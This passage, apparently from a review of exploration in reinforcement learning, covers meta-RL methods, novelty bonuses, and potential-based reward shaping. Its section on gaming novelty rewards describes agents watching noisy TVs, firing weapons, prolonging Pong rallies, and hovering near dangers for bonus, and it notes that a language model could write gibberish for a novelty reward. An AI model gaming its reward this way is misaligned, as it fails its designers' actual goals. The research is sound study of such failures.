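In the rooms with traps, the HyperX agent moved around while the bonus was high. It lost reward by stepping on traps and did not learn to return to the treasures. Its score rose towards zero as the bonus shrank, but only because it moved less. The final agent still moved more than the RL² and VariBAD agents, though mostly over squares it had already visited, and its average score of −0.2 was slightly worse than theirs. Training for ten times as long or a tenth as long gave the same result, because the bonus always faded by the end.

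Earlier experiments showed that when a bonus leads an agent to a reward, the agent can keep collecting that reward after the bonus is removed. In the Treasure Rooms, a discovery in one room is useless in the next, so only the habit of exploring could have carried over, but it didn't. The bonus made the agent explore, but it didn't make exploration worthwhile for the task reward.

The result covers one algorithm and one way of reducing the bonus. Norman and Clune used the standard settings for similar grid worlds and found no improvement from the variations they tried. A schedule that kept the bonus until the agent could exploit reliably might still work. HyperX instead reduces the bonus over time, whether or not the agent has reached that point.

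### Training the explorer on someone else's success

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. The explore policy plays an episode, and then the exploit policy plays one in the same environment, with a memory of everything the explore policy has seen there. The exploit policy learns to get as much reward as it can in its own episode. The explore policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploit policy gets more reward than before, and its own reward doesn't count.

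In practice, both policies learn by copying their own best episodes. The exploit policy copies an episode if its reward matches or beats the best so far in that environment. The explore policy copies an episode if the exploit episode that follows it beats the best so far. These invented figures show how this works, with a starting best of 0.

| Round | Reward while exploring | Reward while exploiting | Copy the explore episode? | Copy the exploit episode? |
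|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | No | No |

The second explore episode lost 1.5 units, but the program copies it because it found a treasure that the exploit policy could collect. An algorithm that added the rewards from exploring and exploiting would record a net loss of 0.3 for that round and discourage the behaviour that found the treasure.

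After training, the program tries different numbers of explore episodes on new environments and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward, counting the reward lost while exploring. The combined agent does give up immediate reward for later reward, but neither policy has learned to make that trade-off. The explore policy ignores the reward it loses, and the exploit policy doesn't try to learn anything for later. The program uses the same number of explore episodes for all environments of that kind, so the agent can't stop exploring early if it finds something excellent in its first episode.

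Of the three causes of passing up immediate reward, the value of information is closest to what drives First-Explore's exploration, though only its value for the next exploit episode counts. Norman and Clune give the example of searching a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but the searcher then has to cross old ground on later days. First-Explore's training objective doesn't favour searching the quarter. They suggest rewarding each explore episode based on all the exploit episodes that follow.

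Ignoring penalties while exploring could also be dangerous outside a simulation. Norman and Clune describe a robot chef that tries a new recipe and makes mistakes that damage the kitchen or endanger people. A negative reward for those mistakes would have little effect on its explore policy. Norman and Clune propose adding a safety penalty to that policy's training, but did not test one. Too strong a penalty could presumably bring back the original problem of an agent that learns not to explore.

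### Knowing what information is for

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) had already described a similar problem, in which a robot has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and can't learn to cook until it can find them. In the paper's setting, the agent has one episode to explore and only the reward from later episodes counts, so the agent loses no task reward by exploring.

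An agent can still get stuck before it learns to explore. In the simplest example from Liu and colleagues, one action reveals which of several others will give a reward of 1 in the next episode. At first the agent can't use that information, so it rates the informative action no higher than the rest and takes it only by chance. If it chose at random among eight actions one time in ten, it would take the informative one about once in 80 episodes. The agent learns eventually, but Liu and colleagues prove that for longer tasks the delay grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the bandit with a sure arm, by contrast, training discourages the agent from exploring.

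The DREAM method gives every training environment an identification number. The exploit policy receives a compressed code for that number, so it can learn to cook in kitchen 17 before the agent has learned to search any kitchen. Training keeps the code as short as possible, so the code should record where the ingredients are but not the colour of the walls. The explore policy gets a reward for each step that makes the code easier to guess from what the policy has seen, minus a small penalty per step.

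This is a bonus for information gain, but only for information the exploit policy can use. In one test, four coloured buses go to places near possible goals, and grey buses go nowhere useful. DREAM learned to ride every coloured bus while exploring and to ignore the grey ones. Without the compression step, it wasted its exploration on grey buses. In a second version, a map shows where each coloured bus goes, and DREAM learned to visit the map.

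The other methods, including E-RL², a variant of RL² that ignores reward from the exploration episode, did not learn to explore well in either version. Even with perfect Thompson sampling, an agent would not read the map, because it would guess where the buses go and then act as if it already knew.

E-RL² failed even though RL² succeeded in Norman and Clune's tests when exploring didn't require giving up reward. A likely reason is that pulling an arm or stepping on a treasure gives information and reward together, so the agent can discover both by accident, whereas a map never gives reward itself.

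DREAM also solved a 3D task in which the agent had to walk round a barrier and read a sign to learn which object to collect. Collecting the wrong object reduced the reward by 1, and the other trained methods learned to avoid every object. But DREAM must be given a number that identifies the training environment it is in. Norman and Clune argue that this would make it hard to use where each training environment appears only once, since the exploit policy could not learn what an unfamiliar number means.

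### Exploration from reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) are much more optimistic in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They argue that an agent will learn to explore from task reward alone if the environment repeats and the agent can remember what happened in it. They expected that training would also have to give weight to reward in later episodes.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. One task was a bandit with three arms, each with its own chance of giving a reward. The other was a grid with holes, where reaching a goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t. After each episode, the environment changed with probability 1/n, so each one lasted n episodes on average.

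The standard agent had n = 30, a memory of 1,024 tokens and a discount factor of 0.9 between episodes. Each of the other rows changes one of these settings. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that knows the environment.

| Setting | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Environment lasts 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Environment lasts 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
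| Environment lasts 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No weight on later episodes | little change | 0.41 |

In the bandit, the standard agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. The results clearly support the claim that the agent needs repetition and memory, but both would also matter to an agent that never explored on purpose. Such an agent would have nothing useful to remember without repetition, and it would need memory to return to a good arm it found by luck. Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration from a high score, so a fall in the score doesn't by itself show that the agent explored less.

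The last row is the most surprising. An agent trained with no weight on later episodes has no reason to give up immediate reward for information, yet in the bandit it still tried different arms at first and then settled down. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent's value estimates vary with the exact contents of its memory, much as if they were drawn at random. Always choosing the arm with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. The researchers filled the memory with random play before each test, which would supply the variation.

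If they are right, this agent takes what looks best at the time and explores only because its estimates vary, not because it is patient or values information. They acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism theoretically. In the grid, where a discovery takes several steps, giving weight to later episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67, so the agent probably did learn something about exploring from long-term reward there. Even then, it sometimes failed to find a goal, or found one early by chance and stopped looking.

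### Whether the two results conflict

Norman and Clune found that maximising total reward can teach an agent not to explore, but Rentschler and Roberts found that it can also teach an agent to explore. Two differences between the experiments could explain this, although neither paper tests whether they do.

The first is where the training data came from. An RL² agent learns from its own actions, so when it stops exploring, it also stops collecting examples of what exploring leads to. Rentschler and Roberts collected all their training data beforehand with uniformly random actions. The data covered every arm about equally, whatever the agent preferred, so the agent could learn to use a good arm without first having to find it.

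The second difference is that their bandit has no arm with a guaranteed reward. All three arms look alike at the start, so the agent gives up no expected reward by trying one rather than another. This resembles the version of Norman and Clune's bandit in which the first arm gives no reward, where RL² also did well. The grid has no penalties either, since falling into a hole only ends the episode without reward.

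The example with the informative action suggests that the data matter more than the learning rule. Both Liu and colleagues, in that example, and Rentschler and Roberts used Q-learning, but the agent that collected its own data was slow to learn that exploring was useful. A stronger test would be to train Rentschler and Roberts's agent on the bandit with a sure arm, once on random data and once on data it collected itself. If this explanation is right, the agent should explore after training on random data and pull only the sure arm after training on its own.

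So the two results are probably compatible. Total reward over many episodes can favour exploration, but the agent needs enough experience of using its discoveries to learn that exploring increases that total. A designer can supply that experience with random data, a separate explore policy or information about the training environments, without rewarding novelty.

### Language models with several attempts

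*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that act in games and on websites. A small model, Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it writes notes on what went wrong and reads them before trying again. The training method, LaMer, uses task reward from all three attempts, with each later attempt weighted by a further factor of 0.6. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method tested, which trains on single attempts. It shows the percentage of tasks the model solved within one, two and three attempts.

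| Task | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| *Minesweeper* | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

In *Minesweeper* and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the third. LaMer's training measure counts a success as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. By that measure, LaMer averages 0.60 in *Minesweeper* and GiGPO 0.54. The agent never gains by passing up a certain success, because a success ends the task and a later one counts for less. It can only accept a lower chance of succeeding now for a better chance later.

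The lower first score may not be a deliberate sacrifice. GiGPO trains a model only for single attempts, while LaMer also trains it to recover from failure, which could make LaMer's model slightly worse at first attempts. *Sokoban* shows that better recovery doesn't require exploration in the usual sense, since the whole board is visible from the start. Jiang and colleagues did find that LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of ordinarily trained models, though less varied than the untrained model's.

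They also changed the weight on later attempts. A factor of 0.6 worked best in *Sokoban* and WebShop, while *Minesweeper*, where the agent has more hidden information to uncover, benefited from a higher factor of 0.9.

These agents had little reward to lose by exploring early in training. Before training, the model solved fewer than 7 per cent of tasks on its first attempt, and it had no equivalent of an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. LaMer's success therefore doesn't show that language models would avoid the failure seen in RL².

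Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reduce the incentive to succeed early. They reward each episode for its improvement on the previous one. Over three episodes with rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, the sum is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so only the last episode counts. In training they also discount later episodes by 0.6, which makes the cancellation incomplete and leaves the first reward with a weight of 0.4.

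The agent trained by Yang and colleagues solved 40.6 per cent of *Sokoban* puzzles on its first attempt and 77.3 per cent by its last, compared with 71.9 per cent for GiGPO and 68.8 per cent for LaMer on the same tests. Part of that rise comes from having more chances, because the measure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. They attribute the slow start to strategic probing. But their training gives the agent less reason to succeed early, so one would expect a weak first attempt even from an agent that learned nothing useful by failing.

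## How do agents game a reward for novelty?

When the things that earn a novelty bonus are not worth learning about, an agent can go on collecting bonus without finding out anything useful. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward as written while failing at what the designer wanted it to encourage. (Detachment is the opposite failure, in which the agent misses bonus that is still available.)

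Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can fail. The model may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The model may lack information it needs, or be too simple for the pattern. Finally, training may fail to find the best prediction the model could make. Only a shortage of examples means a place is new, but an agent rewarded for prediction error earns the bonus in all four cases. An agent that maximises the bonus will go wherever the error lasts longest.

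### Randomness that nobody can learn

Suppose the bonus is the squared error in predicting a number, and a button makes a machine show 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so every press earns 0.25, however long the model trains. Visiting a new corridor might earn 1 the first time, 0.5 the second, 0.25 the third and so on. The corridor gives larger bonuses at first, but they never add up to more than 2, and the button passes that total on the ninth press.

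The button is more attractive to a more patient agent, because pressing it forever is worth 0.25/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent could instead take a task reward of 1, which would end the game and any further bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent takes the task reward if γ is below 0.75 and keeps pressing if γ is above it.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea with a simulated television. The agent moved through a 3D maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could walk forwards, turn 15 degrees either way or stand still, and it earned a task reward of 1 only at the goal. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal, but those with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel.

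The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. One of the two bonuses in this test used Pathak and colleagues' summary, which is meant to leave out things like leaves in a breeze. It offers little protection against a TV with a remote control, because a change of channel shows which action the agent took, so training can result in a summary that includes the screen.

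*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found a similar effect in a small grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Without this noise, an agent with a prediction-error bonus visited more states than an agent with no bonus, but adding the noise sharply reduced the number it visited. The noise had almost no effect on an agent whose bonus accounted for the randomness.

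These researchers added the noise to create a trap, so their experiments do not show how often such traps arise by themselves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* had not found the effect in its games. Two months later, Burda and colleagues saw it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They changed RND only by making its second network predict a summary of the next screen from the current screen and action. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, such a repeat can decide whether the agent crosses into the next one, so nobody can predict which room will appear.

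The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, less than a sixth of the score without a bonus and far below RND's. It behaved similarly in *Private Eye*, where it averaged 33 points, about a third of the score without a bonus. In both games, the bonus led the agent to give up reward that ordinary training would have found, and the agent did not earn more later.

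RND's fixed target does not fully solve the problem, because a TV that shows many different random pictures keeps producing inputs on which the second network has not trained. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with SGCRL, which trains an agent to reach a given goal and has no novelty bonus, in a maze with a noisy TV in one room. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the TV room as the SGCRL agent. It visited 91 per cent of the possible states, counting the different states of the TV, while SGCRL visited 36 per cent. Yet the TV reduced RND's success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for SGCRL.

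### How much of the harm is distraction?

Noise on the screen can also make a task harder for an agent that gets no reward for novelty, as a comparison in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) shows. Agents had two minutes to reach a goal as often as possible in a 3D maze with a new layout each time, earning a reward of 10 per visit. In some versions, a TV covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. It showed either constantly changing noise, noise that changed only when the agent took a special action, or one of 30 animal pictures, which the same action changed at random. The table gives average task reward over 30 runs.

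| Bonus | No TV | Constant noise | Noise on command | Pictures on command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Distance from remembered observations | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| New positions in the maze | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 37.4 |

The agent without a bonus lost 57 to 69 per cent of its reward, although nothing rewarded it for using the TV. The prediction-error agent lost only slightly more, 68 to 71 per cent. The agent in the last row earned its bonus for new positions, which the program read directly from the simulator, so the TV could not affect that bonus. It still lost about a third of its task reward, probably because random pixels make it harder for a policy to learn from what the agent sees.

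So most of the harm in this task probably did not come from curiosity. The results from the nine-room maze can't separate the two effects, because the agent without a bonus never reached the goal, even without the TV. The agent that went back and forth in *Montezuma's Revenge* is better evidence of distraction, since the game was equally random for the agents that did well.

### Novelty that the agent makes for itself

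Savinov and colleagues call an agent a "couch potato" if it keeps earning a bonus from actions with unpredictable results. They write that the agent in the nine-room maze learned to switch channels forever. This overstates the earlier finding, because some of those agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

In their own example, which involves no TV, an agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to fire its weapon, a standard action in their mazes, until it ran out of ammunition. Each shot changed the view in a way that was hard for the model to predict. These changes may not have been truly random, since a model too simple to learn a pattern also keeps making errors. Either way, the agent could get the bonus wherever it stood.

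The researchers then removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The prediction-error agent scored 72, while an agent with no reward at all scored 191 and one with the researchers' own bonus scored 475. The prediction-error agent's coverage had risen early in training and then declined. Removing the firing action raised its score only to 87, compared with 217 for the agent with no reward. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the prediction-error agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes most of the view.

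Firing did less harm when there was a goal to find. In mazes where the goal was never in the starting room, the prediction-error agent averaged 11.2 units of task reward, compared with 8.6 without a bonus, though results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance. With doors along the way, the averages were 2.7 with the bonus and 1.5 without. The prediction-error bonus may have helped a little, but much less than the one from Savinov and colleagues, which raised the averages to 24.7 in the mazes without doors and 8.5 in those with them. Their bonus depends on distance in steps, so a shot, which takes only one step, should earn little.

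An agent can also create novelty by prolonging a situation. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents on Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. In *Pong*, games kept getting longer after the score had stopped improving, because the agent kept the ball in play instead of trying to win points. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke and began cycling through background colours. These agents had no task reward to neglect, but their behaviour shows that a curiosity bonus favours prolonging the game when that produces more novelty than winning a point. A language model that earns a bonus for unusual text can collect it even more easily by writing gibberish.

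### Novelty from danger

Burda and colleagues noticed another habit in their RND agents and called it "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, but they don't report how often it happened in either game.

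"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states may keep their bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. With a simple count bonus, for example, a safe corridor the agent has visited 10,000 times earns 0.01, while a position above a skull that it has reached only 100 times earns 0.1. A record of RND's bonus during one game fits this explanation. The bonus spikes when the agent narrowly escapes an enemy or loses a life, as well as when it passes a difficult obstacle or picks up an object.

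The way Burda and colleagues counted bonuses may also have contributed. They counted them across games, so the agent could keep earning bonuses after dying. They did not test whether it would leave the skull alone if death ended the bonuses. Counting this way does not always make agents reckless. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* also counted bonuses across games, and its agents tended to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen.

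The skull-dancing agent gave up little of the task reward it knew how to get, because it had already collected what it could. But it still risked its life for experience that probably taught it little about the task.

### An alarm and a display

Better models and longer training might prevent these failures. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) leave training out of the analysis. They work out which policies would earn the most from a given bonus, then ask whether those policies also gather the best evidence about the world.

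Their main example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to never, 1/4 to the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its first action chooses one of two permanent modes:

- In inspection mode, the display shows once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then switches off.
- In play mode, the display never gives that answer. It keeps showing a digit, which depends on the button the agent presses, and a colour, which depends on a fair coin flip.

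After the first step, the agent observes the display and the alarm in turn, and it can observe the alarm in both modes.

Inspection gives strictly better evidence than play mode. An agent that has inspected knows how the display works, so it can simulate what play mode would have shown by flipping its own coins. An agent in play mode cannot recover the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Whatever rule the agent uses to guess the answer, there is a possible world in which it is wrong at least half the time.

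A count bonus nevertheless favours play mode. The machine has four possible observations, and the bonus for each shrinks as it recurs. In inspection mode, nearly every observation after the first is the same, because a blank display and a silent alarm have the same label, so the bonus over 100 observations totals at most 20.4. Pressing one button repeatedly in play mode earns about 30 because the observations are spread over more labels. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest total skips inspection if the bonus covers at least 64 observations. If it covers infinitely many without discounting, every policy's total is infinite and the two modes tie.

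With a surprise bonus, the agent earns the number of bits needed to encode each observation, given its forecast. It earns 2 bits on average for the first observation in either mode. After that, it earns 1 bit for each display observation in play mode, because of the coin flip, and nothing in inspection mode. The alarm is also more surprising to an agent that has not inspected, so the alarm's first chance to ring earns the agent 0.81 bits on average in play mode and 0.5 in inspection mode.

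Play mode therefore earns the same expected reward as inspection at the first step and never less afterwards. The discount factor γ changes only how much each step counts, so no value between 0 and 1 can make inspection the better choice. The next table shows the expected totals in bits, with information gain for comparison.

| γ | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information gain, inspecting | Information gain, playing |
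|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 2.91 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 | 8.01 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 2.96 | 53.66 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 3 | no limit | 2 | 2 |

Raising γ makes the problem worse, because the agent then gives more weight to future coin flips. Improving the predictor would not help either, because the agent's forecasts in this example are already as good as they can be.

Empowerment fails for a different reason. In play mode, the agent's choice of button determines the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control at each display step. When the display is off, its buttons affect nothing. The policies with the most empowerment therefore skip inspection at every γ between 0 and 1 and keep controlling a display from which the agent can learn nothing.

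### When rewards for information work

Rewarding information gain favors inspection, the right choice in the alarm example, at every γ below 1. Either mode eventually provides 2 bits about the alarm. An agent that inspects gets one of them immediately, while an agent in play mode has to wait for both. The advantage of inspecting therefore shrinks as γ rises and disappears at γ = 1, where there is no discounting. The agent can then skip inspection without losing any reward, even though no finite wait will give it the answer that inspection gives.

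Viteri and colleagues also study three other bonuses for changes in belief. One sums the squared changes in the probability of each possible world, another sums the absolute changes, and a third sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All three favour inspection at every γ below 1, but the last two can go wrong in other cases. In a second example, the world consists of four unknown bits. One policy learns all four at once, while another learns three, one at a time, and never learns the fourth.

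When the reward is the sum of absolute changes in probability, an agent can earn more by learning three bits one at a time than by learning all four at once. Learning all four raises the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, for a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit always gives a total change of 1, so three separate bits earn 3. Rewarding information gain avoids this, because the complete answer earns 4 bits and the partial one earns 3. Rewarding the squared changes also favours the complete answer.

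The strongest guarantee for information gain and squared changes is that, without discounting, both bonuses give a higher total to any policy that gathers strictly better evidence. It applies when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability at the start. The alarm example, with its infinitely many possible delays, shows why the guarantee needs such a condition. The proof also assumes that the agent has the right list of possible worlds and updates its beliefs exactly, which practical programs can only approximate.

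A reward for compression progress can also fail to favour information about the world over noise. Suppose one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other produces a random bit. After either press, the machine repeats the resulting bit forever. A compressor without information about which button is which cannot distinguish the two histories. Viteri and colleagues show that, for any fixed compressor of an idealised kind, the buttons can be wired so that pressing the random one earns as much reward as any policy can. This does not mean that every policy with the highest reward presses the random button.

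These results all concern optimal policies, which may differ from what a learning algorithm would find. An imperfect learner might inspect by accident or learn something useful on its way to a bad policy. The alarm environment also has no task reward. If the agent later earned enough for correctly saying whether the alarm would ever ring, it would have a reason to inspect even without a bonus.

### People get distracted too

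*The curse of optimism* (Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people fall into the same kind of trap. Participants searching for rewards kept returning to a highly random region that contained none. Those with more reason to expect other rewards somewhere were more distracted by it. Models that seek novelty fitted participants' behaviour better than models that seek information gain. The researchers suggest that people use novelty, even though it can mislead them, because it takes little computation, which is also a large part of its appeal to engineers.

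### When proper exploration is harmful

An agent can also come to harm by exploring exactly as its designer intended, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents whose behaviour is guaranteed to eventually become as good as possible in any environment from a very broad class.

An agent with that guarantee cannot permanently rule out an action just because it looks bad. In some possible environment, that action leads to something much better, and the agent can find out whether it is in that environment only by trying the action. So if the real environment contains an action that destroys or permanently disables the agent, the agent will try that action too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that such an agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming, roughly, that it never reaches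 a state so good that nothing better is conceivable.

Many proofs about exploration avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, a designer has to give up either the guarantee or the agent's safety. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give up the guarantee and have a mentor explore instead, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from the exploration. The agent's performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

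## Can a novelty reward be built so that the agent still does its task?

Agents also learn to exploit extra rewards that have nothing to do with novelty. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe two examples from the late 1990s in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles without arriving. A robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Both could collect the extra reward repeatedly without making progress. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that prevents this.

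### Potential-based shaping

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

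To see why, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent walks from a starting room with potential 1 to a hall with potential 2, a doorway with potential 5, and finally the goal, which has potential 0 and ends the task.

| Step | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hall to doorway | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Doorway to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4.05 |

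The total is −1. In symbols, with Φ₀ to Φ₃ for the four potentials, it is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (this is called a telescoping sum). Since the goal has potential 0, only −Φ₀ is left, which is the same for every route from the starting room to the goal.

Going in circles doesn't help either. An agent that walks from the hall to the doorway and back gains 2.5 and then loses 3.2, which comes to −0.38 after discounting. If it does this forever, the total is −0.38/(1 − 0.81) = −2, the same as if it went straight from the hall to the goal. The extra reward changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

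The original proof covers tasks that never end or that end in one fixed final state. If an episode can stop in other states, for example because time runs out, the agent can gain by stopping in a state with high potential. Marek Grześ fixed this problem in a 2017 paper by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends.

A count bonus doesn't have this form. The agent earns it on entering a state and loses nothing on leaving, so walking back and forth between two cells always earns a positive total. The bonus also shrinks with each visit, which no fixed potential can reproduce. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes more generally that the classical guarantee is for fixed potentials, but in current systems novelty wears off and value estimates improve during training.

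### Potentials for what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues get round this by making the agent's knowledge part of its state. The potential φ is then a function of the history h, which records every state, action and task reward so far:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For example, φ could be the number of different rooms the agent has visited. Entering a new room raises φ permanently, and going back to an old one leaves it unchanged.

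To work out what φ ought to measure, they divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. Let V*(s, h) be the expected task return of an agent that is in state s, knows h, and explores and exploits as well as possible from then on. Let h₀ be the history of an agent that has learned nothing yet. Then

value of opportunity = V*(s, h₀)

value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity is what being in that place is worth to a newcomer, and the value of information is what the agent's experience adds. For the caterpillar on its weed, with γ = 0.95, the value of opportunity is 600, since a newcomer's best plan is to go and taste the bush. If the caterpillar already knew that the bush held food, it could expect 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it knew that the bush was empty, it could expect only 420, so the value of information would be −180.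 The bush has a one in ten chance of holding food, so the value of knowing whether it does is 62.5 on average.

Most novelty bonuses roughly signal the value of information, while a reward for getting closer to a goal signals the value of opportunity. Either signal can be wrong. For example, a driverless taxi that loses reward for surprises might avoid Times Square because the adverts there are unpredictable, even though they pose no danger.

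### Two guarantees

The stronger guarantee is for meta-reinforcement learning, where training chooses between whole ways of learning. If the extra reward is potential-based over histories, any way of learning that is best for the combined reward is also best for the task reward alone, averaged over the environments the agent may face. Lidayan and colleagues prove that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every environment. With a potential-based reward, a way of learning that falls slightly short of the best combined return falls short of the best task return by the same amount.

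In their setting, only the outer training process receives the extra reward, so the reward gives the agent no information about its environment. If the agent has a fixed number of steps, φ must be zero at the end.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs more conditions, because the agent maximises its return over one episode at a time. For an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the extra rewards add up to

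γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ)

where hₜ₊ₙ is the history after those N steps. The agent can't change φ(hₜ), but it can raise the other term by visiting a new room during the episode. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that never falls and never exceeds some limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can hardly favour one policy over another. For any margin ε, however small, there is a training step after which any policy the agent settles on that maximises the combined return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

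This guarantee doesn't limit how long that takes, and the bonus can distract the agent in the meantime. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent will find a policy that maximises the combined return. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the designer has to add the extra rewards for the missing steps to the last step taken.

Prediction error doesn't meet the conditions because it can fall as well as rise. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which is an ordinary potential of the 1999 kind. The other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which can only rise, up to perfect accuracy. In their row of eight states with a TV near the start, agents given both potentials found the task reward sooner than agents without a bonus and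 didn't settle on watching TV. Each potential also worked on its own. The designer can occasionally update the fixed model and the examples, but only between episodes.

### A bandit, levers and a car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the guarantee for meta-learning on a slot machine with two arms. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent had ten pulls on each new machine. Without a bonus, the agent gradually learned during training to switch between arms less. It had been exploring too much, so a bonus for exploiting helped. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm rewarded it first.

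If γ = 0.8 and the agent has pulled that arm three times, pulling it again earns an extra 0.8 × 4 − 3 = 0.2, while pulling the other arm earns 0.8 × 3 − 3 = −0.6. The potential drops to zero at the end of the ten pulls, which cancels the advantage. Agents trained this way learned faster and still ended up with the best strategy. When the researchers used the number of pulls directly as a reward, the agents learned to stay with the first winning arm even if it was the bad one, which happens one time in ten when an agent pulls at random until it wins.

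The second test was closer to a novelty bonus. One of 100 levers gave a reward of 10 and the others gave nothing. The potential was the number of different levers tried, and γ was 0.9. After 40 levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1 to the reward and pulling an old one adds −4, so trying a new lever is better by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every lever and no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than those that relied on ε-greedy, and still learned to pull the right one every time. Agents with a bonus for the variety of their last ten pulls kept switching between the right lever and others, which earned them more total reward but less task reward.

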